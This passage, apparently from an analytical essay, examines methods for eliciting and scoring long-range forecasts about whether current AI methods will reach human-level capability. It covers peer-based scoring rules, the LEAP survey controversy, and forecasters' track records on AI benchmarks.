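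Conditional questions also produce many forecasts that can never be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a LEAP round in which panelists forecast many risks under specific scenarios for AI progress. This helps estimate how much risk rapid progress adds. But at most one of several competing scenarios will come true, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others.

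### Named judges

Another approach is to name a judge in advance. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute that the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The median expert gave 3%, 45.5% and 85% for the same years.

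A judge spares everyone a long argument about definitions, but forecasters then have to predict the judge. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of AGI by 2070, this time defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The table compares these answers with the tournament forecasts of people who also filled in the later survey:

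| Median forecast | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2070, as the survey defined it |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 21% | 13% |
| All experts | 45.5% | 25% |
| Specialists in AI | 46% | 20% |

All three groups gave the later date a lower probability. Participants may have thought that Bostrom would be satisfied with much less than a full substitute for human labour. Some of the gap could have other causes, because many more people answered the later survey, it offered no reward for accuracy, and only five of the specialists had answered the question about Bostrom. But the institute ran the later survey just as ChatGPT came out, and that release should have raised the forecasts if it had any effect.

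A question that runs to 2100 will also outlast any judge who is an adult today, so organisers need a rule for replacing the judge. Institutions last longer, but they have their own motives. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved within that country by 31 July 2026?* had a deadline and used a government as judge. A statement by an American official that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have counted, but the same statement by OpenAI would not. A forecaster would have had to consider what officials might gain from such an announcement as well as what AI could do.

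### Why long-run market prices mislead

Prediction markets reward accuracy without a scoring formula, since traders who are right make money. But traders have to wait for that money until the question is settled. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay no more than 1 / 1.05^20 = 0.38 dollars today for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar in twenty years.

This can leave the price anywhere in a wide range, rather than simply too low. In most markets, the prices of a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket add up to a dollar. Suppose the question resolves in twenty years and every trader thinks "yes" is 90% likely. A "yes" ticket is then worth 34 cents today and a "no" ticket is worth 4 cents. A newcomer should buy "yes" only if it costs less than 34 cents, and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 96 cents. At any price in between, neither ticket is worth buying, so the market could show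 40% or 90% for years even though every trader agrees.

A market could fix this by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Play money doesn't avoid the problem, because a trader who puts it into a market that closes in 2049 can't use it for bets that pay out sooner. Traders can also sell their tickets early, but their profit then depends on what other traders will think, not on whether current methods are enough.

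Some forecasters may not care about a distant reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who forecasts the chance that their firm will go bankrupt and will be paid only if it survives. The employee's best answer is zero, because accuracy matters to them only if the firm survives. The same problem arises for anyone who expects AGI to cause a catastrophe, or to make everyone so rich that a forecasting prize is trivial.

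### Scoring people against one another

If organisers can't wait for the outcome, they can compare forecasters with one another. This is called intersubjective resolution because a group's answers settle the question.

The simplest version rewards people for giving the same answer. Lehmann describes an early computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if their labels matched. The game produced many labels cheaply, but matching rewards people for withholding what only they know. A player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to type "lynx", since the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

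A better version scores each person against the average of everyone's forecasts. The average is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast, so it can substitute for the unknown outcome. Forecasters who believe this, and expect the others to be honest, have some reason to give their own best estimate.

Karger and colleagues proposed a variation in 2021 called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide the forecasters into groups, and each member earns more the closer their group's median is to that of another group, whose answers they can't see. If both groups are trying to work out the truth from similar evidence, each group's best prediction of the other should be its own best estimate of the truth.

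They tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who each worked on ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three payment schemes:

- Some received no reward for accuracy.
- Others were scored against the actual outcomes with a proper scoring rule.
- The rest earned more for predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters.

People in the reciprocal group were significantly more accurate than those with no reward, and not significantly less accurate than those scored on the outcomes. This result is encouraging because the researchers could check everyone's forecasts against what happened. In a second study, they used the method to estimate how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, which nobody can observe directly.

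Lehmann points out that the experiment differed from the original proposal, in which ordinary groups predict each other. Participants may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, in which case predicting their forecasts is almost the same as predicting the outcome. It isn't clear which group participants could trust in that way on the question of AI methods. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the near future, and AI researchers are no better tested on whether current methods will reach human-level capability.

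### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers without favouring popular ones. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each option. A person who chooses answer k receives:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this person's prediction. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

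The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The same comparison picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, but here it is used to score each person. The second part is a log score for the person's predictions, with a maximum of zero for predicting every share exactly.

Suppose that 30% of a large panel say current methods will be enough, but the panel predicted that about 20% would. Each person who said yes gets ln(30/20) = 0.41, while each of the majority who said no gets ln(70/80) = −0.13. With α set to 1, someone who predicted 25% for yes loses less than 0.01 in the second part of the score, and someone who predicted 10% loses 0.15.

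The argument for honesty relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes current methods are enough will usually expect that view to be more common than a doubter would. Each person should therefore expect their own true opinion to be more common than the whole group predicts, so reporting it gives the best expected score. This holds only if the group is large, everyone else is honest, and people infer others' opinions roughly as the theory assumes.

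Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of this general kind and concludes that nobody should rely on them yet. The evidence that they work is sparse and weak, mostly because the methods are so complicated. Rewards can't influence people's answers if people don't understand how their answers affect the rewards. The formula above has this problem, so an organiser would probably have to ask respondents to trust that honest answers are rewarded.

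### Do these methods reward guessing the consensus?

One objection to scoring forecasters against each other is that they will try to predict each other's answers. Suppose an engineer has seen unpublished results that justify a 90% probability, but expects the rest of the panel to average 40%. If organisers score the engineer by squared distance from that average, the engineer expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying 90% and none for saying 40%. The engineer therefore has a reason to say 40%, which would deprive the panel of the one forecast that contained new information.

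One reply is that a well-informed group will have most of the evidence, so predicting the group's view is nearly the same as predicting the truth. This is reasonable when each person knows a small part of what the group knows. It fails for the engineer, and it doesn't help when the whole group makes the same mistake, which could easily happen if the forecasters rely on the same papers.

The truth serum answers the objection better, because it can give a minority higher scores than the majority. But it rewards people for reporting what they believe, whether or not their beliefs are correct. If everyone has the same mistaken view of scaling laws, they can all still earn good scores by answering honestly.

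Organisers could also keep some chance of scoring people against reality, which Lehmann notes is enough for a proper scoring rule to work. For instance, they could collect forecasts on whether ten scientific studies will replicate, even if they can afford to repeat only one. This works well when the organisers choose the study at random. It doesn't work for AI methods if a "yes" is much more likely to be settled than a "no", because that brings back the bias towards yes.

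The XPT shows that skill at predicting other people's forecasts is hard to interpret. Participants forecast the risk of human extinction by 2100 and predicted one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the best fifth at predicting others put the risk at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

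Perhaps the good predictors understood the arguments on every side and were right to be less worried. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with typical opinions would have predicted the group well without special understanding. Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is correct.

Other evidence is mildly favourable. Lehmann cites an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on forecasting unlikely events, in which scoring people against a combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. An experiment on Australian box-office takings gave less clear results. People rewarded for being close to the median answer did better than random guessing, but were much less accurate than when the researchers scored them on the outcome. However, the two sets of films were different, and one may have been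 harder to predict. None of these experiments involved a question that would stay open for decades.

### How LEAP settles its questions

LEAP's organisers face all of these problems. Murphy and colleagues describe three ways of settling a question. They prefer to use published data or independent research. If neither exists, they plan to ask the panel to estimate the true value on the day the question closes. The third option is to score panelists against one another, perhaps by reciprocal scoring. They had not chosen a method for doing this by November 2025 and used none on the first three rounds of questions.

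They also leave some questions unscored. For a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, they decided any answer would be too subjective, so they instead offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful written explanations. A survey on current methods could do the same, which would reward people for thinking about the question even though it wouldn't show who was right.

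A majority vote of the panel will settle LEAP's spring 2026 question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists a detailed definition, so the vote shouldn't depend only on how each person uses the word. But a footnote in the same announcement defines AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, while the main definition requires it to beat only the 90th percentile of professionals. A future panel would need to know which definition to apply.

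Organisers could settle a question about methods by asking a panel to vote in 2040 on whether the methods of 2026 were enough. "Yes" and "no" would both settle on the same day, which would remove the bias towards yes. But the forecast would then be about what experts will believe in 2040, and if AGI hadn't arrived by then, the voters would be guessing too.

Panelists who vote on their own forecasts also have a reason to vote for whatever they predicted. One vote among several hundred hardly matters, but organisers could avoid the problem by using different people as forecasters and judges.

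### From a share of votes to a probability

LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. Their forecast for rapid progress was 23%. The panel's first report presented this predicted share of votes as a probability, which shows how easily people confuse a future vote with a future event.

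In November 2025, Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the panelists had never given a probability. For example, forecasters might be asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano in Iceland has erupted since the question was asked. Nearly all the volcanologists will agree, so the correct answer will be close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might therefore answer 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

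Those answers are best if the penalty is the absolute size of the error. LEAP uses the squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, which is 51% for the first person and 49% for the second. Under this rule, if the panel is sure to be unanimous and correct, the predicted share should equal the probability after all.

But a panel on AI progress won't be unanimous. A forum user called titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, imagines a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. The best prediction under LEAP's scoring is:

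0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists

That is 37% of the panel (titotal's post gives 35%), well above the 23% chance the person gives to rapid progress. If the penalty were for absolute error, the best answer would be 13 panelists, or 23%, which matches the person's probability only by coincidence.

The calculation doesn't work in reverse either. Someone who answers 23% might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect a unanimous, correct panel. Or they might be certain that rapid progress won't happen, but expect 23% of the panel to say that it did.

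A third reading is the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had read the question this way and said his mistake was decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. The full text ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, so others probably misread it too.

The institute's researchers defended the question by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened. A direct question would then have no agreed answer to score, but anyone could count the panel's votes. They also trusted the panel as a whole more than any one member. Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens but can still usefully predict what colleagues will say. The researchers added that the error made little difference to the report's conclusions,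 because each of its five main findings had several pieces of evidence.

These are good reasons to ask about votes, but not to report the answers as probabilities. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to match the wording of the question, but the correction can't show which question people thought they were answering.

titotal recommends asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that it will get the most votes, and then for the share of votes it would get if it happened. Organisers could score the last two and still learn what people believe from the first. The same approach would suit a sufficiency forecast, though every extra question makes the survey longer.

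### Was the slowest scenario too fast?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios, which included no option for AI that barely improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also book a well-planned family holiday and write a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Some homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher, with occasional human help. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and worried that calling it "slow" would lead panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

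One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that the average expert predicted that only 28% of votes would go to "slow". If most of the panel had found that scenario wildly ambitious, they should have expected many more people to choose it. He accepted that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have been better.

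The "best match" rule answers the complaint that some futures had no option, but not the worry about influence. Tereick's argument is weaker than it looks, because if the label "slow" did change people's expectations, it would also have affected the 28%. Bouchard pointed to an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median forecast of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The report's author thought this difficulty was specific to very small probabilities, and that probably explains much of the gap.

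Parts of the slow scenario look less ambitious now than in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success. The household robots better support Bouchard's point. Bouchard noted that the Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, although that question set a higher standard. But whether the scenario comes true won't show how much its label influenced the panel. To measure that, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a version with a much slower option and compare the answers.

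## Do past results show whose forecasts to trust?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of whether current methods will reach human-level capability, but the outcomes of many narrower forecasts about AI are already known. If the same people kept getting those right, it would make sense to trust them more on the bigger question.

### Four AI questions from 2022

In the XPT, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered 172 questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 that had settled by September 2025. Four were about AI tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (comprehension questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level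 in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results. "Domain experts" are specialists answering questions in their own field.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such event doesn't discredit a forecaster. But all four results happened. By the superforecasters' forecasts, the chance of that was at most 2.3%, because four results together can't be more likely than the least likely one alone.

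Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology, so their better results on AI may only reflect greater optimism about new technology in general.

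Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts helped much more than choosing between the two groups. It improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile.

Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The pooled forecasts may have beaten the "no change" assumption, but they didn't beat the trend. Both assumptions had an advantage, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a pool of experts on AI progress should at least have to beat a forecast that extends the current trend.

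### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

Three years later, LEAP's panelists made a similar mistake. In late 2025 they forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

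The experts underestimated progress, but the section had only 15 problems, too few to show by how much. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two, so what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks is a difference of about three problems. The site also keeps changing its problems, and GPT-5.2 was scored on an earlier set, from the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out under the institute's post that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total.

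Another LEAP question was about METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was about 3.4 hours, and the Mythos preview had nearly reached that level by May.

Todd (2026) reports more errors in the same direction, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' answers. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Some of the later rise may reflect the corrected version of the test that Epoch AI published in June.

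The largest miss was on research mathematics. In December 2024, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey thought AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't yet validated the solution, and doing so could take years. But Todd notes that by October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other important open problems.

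Todd's list, compiled in October, is biased in the same way as a score based only on settled questions. A forecast for the end of 2026 is clearly too low as soon as AI beats it, but nobody can call it too high until the year is over. The XPT results are less affected, because many of those questions were about what would be true in a fixed year, and the forecasters underestimated AI there too.

### A crowd that was mostly right

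Another group did much better on benchmarks. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
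| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The crowd's forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. It was too optimistic about SWE-Bench and badly underestimated revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based partly on data from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion.

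These forecasters were not representative of the field. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Of the 73% with some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

Results from a single year don't show that young enthusiasts are the best forecasters, because people who expect fast progress look good in any year when progress is fast. The five benchmarks also provide less evidence than five independent tests would, because a new model that does well on one usually does well on the others. We can say only that in 2025 this group's forecasts were about right for benchmark scores and too low for sales.

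### The scenario that ran ahead

The best-known forecast that went wrong in the other direction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that described step by step how AI might automate its own development and then far surpass human abilities in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

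Individual results varied a lot around the average. Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted that the best SWE-Bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

The result also depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged the predictions within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then combined the categories. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The organisation preferred the lower, category-based figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result.

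By August 2026 the estimate had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a single figure. However, they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The missed SWE-Bench prediction was one of these, so part of the improvement may come from dropping those predictions.

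In November, new estimates suggested that the scenario might have been too slow. METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of its own development is five months ahead of the scenario. They didn't regrade the other predictions, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

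The blogger Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported. This shows that even a very bullish forecaster can underestimate AI progress. A single surprise of this size doesn't show that he is a bad forecaster, since someone who makes 25 well-calibrated forecasts of 4% should expect one of them to come true.

A pace of 65% also may not have been an error. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI has a 65% chance of coming later. A scenario set in the most likely year will then usually be too fast, even if the forecaster's probabilities are perfect.

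### What a beaten benchmark shows about current methods

If AI passes tests sooner than experts expected, is that a reason to think current methods are enough to reach AGI?

There is a good argument that recent progress counts against the sceptics. If current methods were close to their limit, progress should have begun to slow, and on most tests it hasn't. Sceptics also named specific weaknesses in advance, with mathematics among the main ones. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". People who thought neural networks could never manage long chains of exact reasoning should now be less sure of that.

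On the other hand, researchers build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. AI could therefore pass every such test and still lack something that human-level work requires.

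How much a forecaster should raise their probability that current methods are enough depends on how surprising the results would have been if they weren't. Suppose someone starts at 50% and thinks such fast progress had an 80% chance if current methods are enough and a 50% chance if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, their probability should rise to 62%. If they instead think the progress had a 75% chance even if current methods aren't enough, because benchmarks measure the easy part of the problem, it should rise only to 52%.

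The new results may also not be evidence about the methods forecasters had in mind. The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, before long reinforcement-learning runs became standard. A superforecaster who thought the methods of 2022 would not win Olympiad gold by 2025 may have been right about those methods. The forecaster's mistake would then have been expecting new methods to arrive more slowly than they did. That would be a reason for optimism about new ideas as well as current methods.

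### Tests and real work

The strongest evidence that benchmarks mislead comes from figures OpenAI and Google published on how often AI succeeds at real work their own staff give it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these figures to show that AI reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's tests and Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

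Some gap was to be expected, because METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. The messiness of real work would then account for the remaining factor of three or four.

A fixed gap of this kind would matter less than it seems to, because AI would make up a factor of 33 in about 20 months if task lengths double every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because task lengths at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If that continues, good test scores are very weak evidence about whether AI will close the rest of the distance to human-level work.

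But a model could become much more capable while its success rate at each task length stayed about the same, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and probably attempt more ambitious ones as the models improve. Naam also arrived at his figure of 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's own number to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

Revenue is harder for the sceptics to explain. If AI had improved only at tests, customers would presumably not have paid twice what an enthusiastic crowd predicted. Still, a company can earn tens of billions of dollars from a tool that makes programmers faster but cannot replace them. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

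### Giving more weight to better forecasters

An organiser who has some settled questions can use them to give the more accurate people more weight in a linear pool. The best-known way to do this with experts is Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke. It works as follows:

1. The organiser asks the experts some "seed questions" about quantities that the organiser knows or will soon know, such as next month's best score on a test.
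2. For each quantity, the experts give a low, a middle and a high value. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The organiser counts how often the truth fell into each of the four ranges that these values create. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
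4. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by chance, get results at least as far from those shares.
5. The weight is this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrow ranges. Experts with a calibration score below some cutoff get no weight at all.

To measure the distance in the fourth step, the organiser calculates:

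distance = 2N × Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell into range i, and pᵢ is the share expected from a calibrated expert. With enough questions, a calibrated expert's distance follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the organiser can read the probability from that standard curve.

The method sensibly aims to reward experts who can accurately judge how much they know. An expert who gives very wide ranges will rarely be wrong but will get a low information score, while one who gives very narrow ranges will often be wrong and get a low calibration score.

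### Why a few questions aren't enough

Weights of this kind are unreliable when there are few seed questions. Suppose three experts answer ten of them. The table shows their calibration scores if the true values outside each expert's ranges are split evenly between above and below, and those inside are split evenly around the expert's middle value.

| True values outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
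|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |

If their ranges are equally narrow, the expert with two misses gets about eight times as much weight as the one with four. But suppose both are slightly overconfident, each with a 25% chance of missing on any question. Each would then have a 28% chance of exactly two misses in ten and a 15% chance of exactly four, so two equally good experts could easily get very different weights.

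The problem is worse with only four questions, the number of AI tests the institute scored in the XPT. If one forecaster gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right in the long run and another gets 60%, the worse forecaster will be ahead after four questions 25% of the time and level 28% of the time. It would take about 120 questions to reduce the chance of the worse forecaster being ahead to about 5%.

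Those calculations assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI progress usually aren't. One way to weight the two XPT groups is to multiply the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred. For the four AI results, this gives 0.2% for the domain experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, so the experts would get 65 times as much weight. But all four results depended heavily on how quickly language models would improve. If they count as a single question measured four times, the right ratio is closer to the fourth root of 65, or 2.8.

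If the experts put 70% on current methods being enough and the superforecasters put 30%, the linear pool is 50% with equal weights, 60% if the experts get 2.8 times the superforecasters' weight, and 69% if they get 65 times. Most of the difference between these pools comes from how one counts the questions rather than from what either group knows about current methods.

Even weights that perfectly reflected experts' skill on the seed questions would measure the wrong skill if those questions didn't resemble the main one. Someone who is good at predicting next year's score on a programming test may have no special insight into whether AI can learn continuously.

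### Short-range skill and long-range beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate XPT participants did not have distinctive views about the long term. The correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and forecasts of long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that short-range skill doesn't carry over to questions about the distant future, or that the measure of skill was too noisy to reveal a connection. The scores were based on 38 questions, so luck affected them and would have hidden part of any real correlation. The result gives no reason to prefer either side's long-term views, but it doesn't prove that track records are useless.

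Epoch AI found something similar in the AI Digest survey, on a question closer to whether current methods are enough. People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what they mean. An example is the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI reports that a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress shows about progress toward AGI. If so, scoring their forecasts of next year's benchmark results would not show which is right about AGI.

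Ajeya Cotra's record is mixed. She came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. But in her influential 2020 model, she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. A retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain in efficiency rather than about a 4-fold one. Cotra had said she was least sure of this part of the model. Someone can therefore be excellent at one-year forecasts and still be badly wrong about a number that matters a great deal over ten years.

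### What discussion did not settle

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of debate in the XPT. The median expert's probability that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 was more than twice the median superforecaster's.

In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

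More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view, because they considered it nine times as likely, but if he hasn't, that would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' view, because both groups thought that outcome very likely (99% and 91%).

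### Academics, laboratory staff and generalists

No group has a record good enough to make the others unnecessary. Academics study AI closely and mostly have no product to sell. But the AI Impacts respondents' forecasts about mathematics were very far off, and many academics see the newest models only after release. Some have also spent years working on a rival approach.

Staff at the leading companies see unreleased models and know which training methods have stopped working, but their judgement of their own tools is harder to trust. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, described by Lifland and colleagues, employees estimated, on average, that AI sped up coding fourfold. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who find AI most useful were less willing to join an experiment that might take it away. Kokotajlo settled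 on a twofold speed-up, between the two estimates.

Company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate, but their public predictions have been only a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that what they said would happen in six months usually happened within six to 18 months. This is one person's informal judgement, and leaders can help make their predictions come true by choosing what to build.

Despite their general track records, superforecasters did worst on the XPT's AI tests. When they disagree with the experts in LEAP, they tend to expect less progress. But superforecasters also differ widely among themselves. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, far above the median expert's 33%. Excluding superforecasters for being too cautious would have removed some of the most optimistic people on the panel.

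The most useful comparison for a sufficiency forecast would be between academics and laboratory staff on the same settled questions, but nobody appears to have published one. LEAP is well placed to do so because it has a mixed panel. Until then, the case for giving company researchers extra weight rests on their access to information rather than their forecasting record.

Outside researchers who work inside the companies could have that access and more independence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November report, and Mother Jones reports that the company has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access. But Anthropic decides whether to let them in, and it redacted their most important evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which is difficult while those organisations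 control the data.
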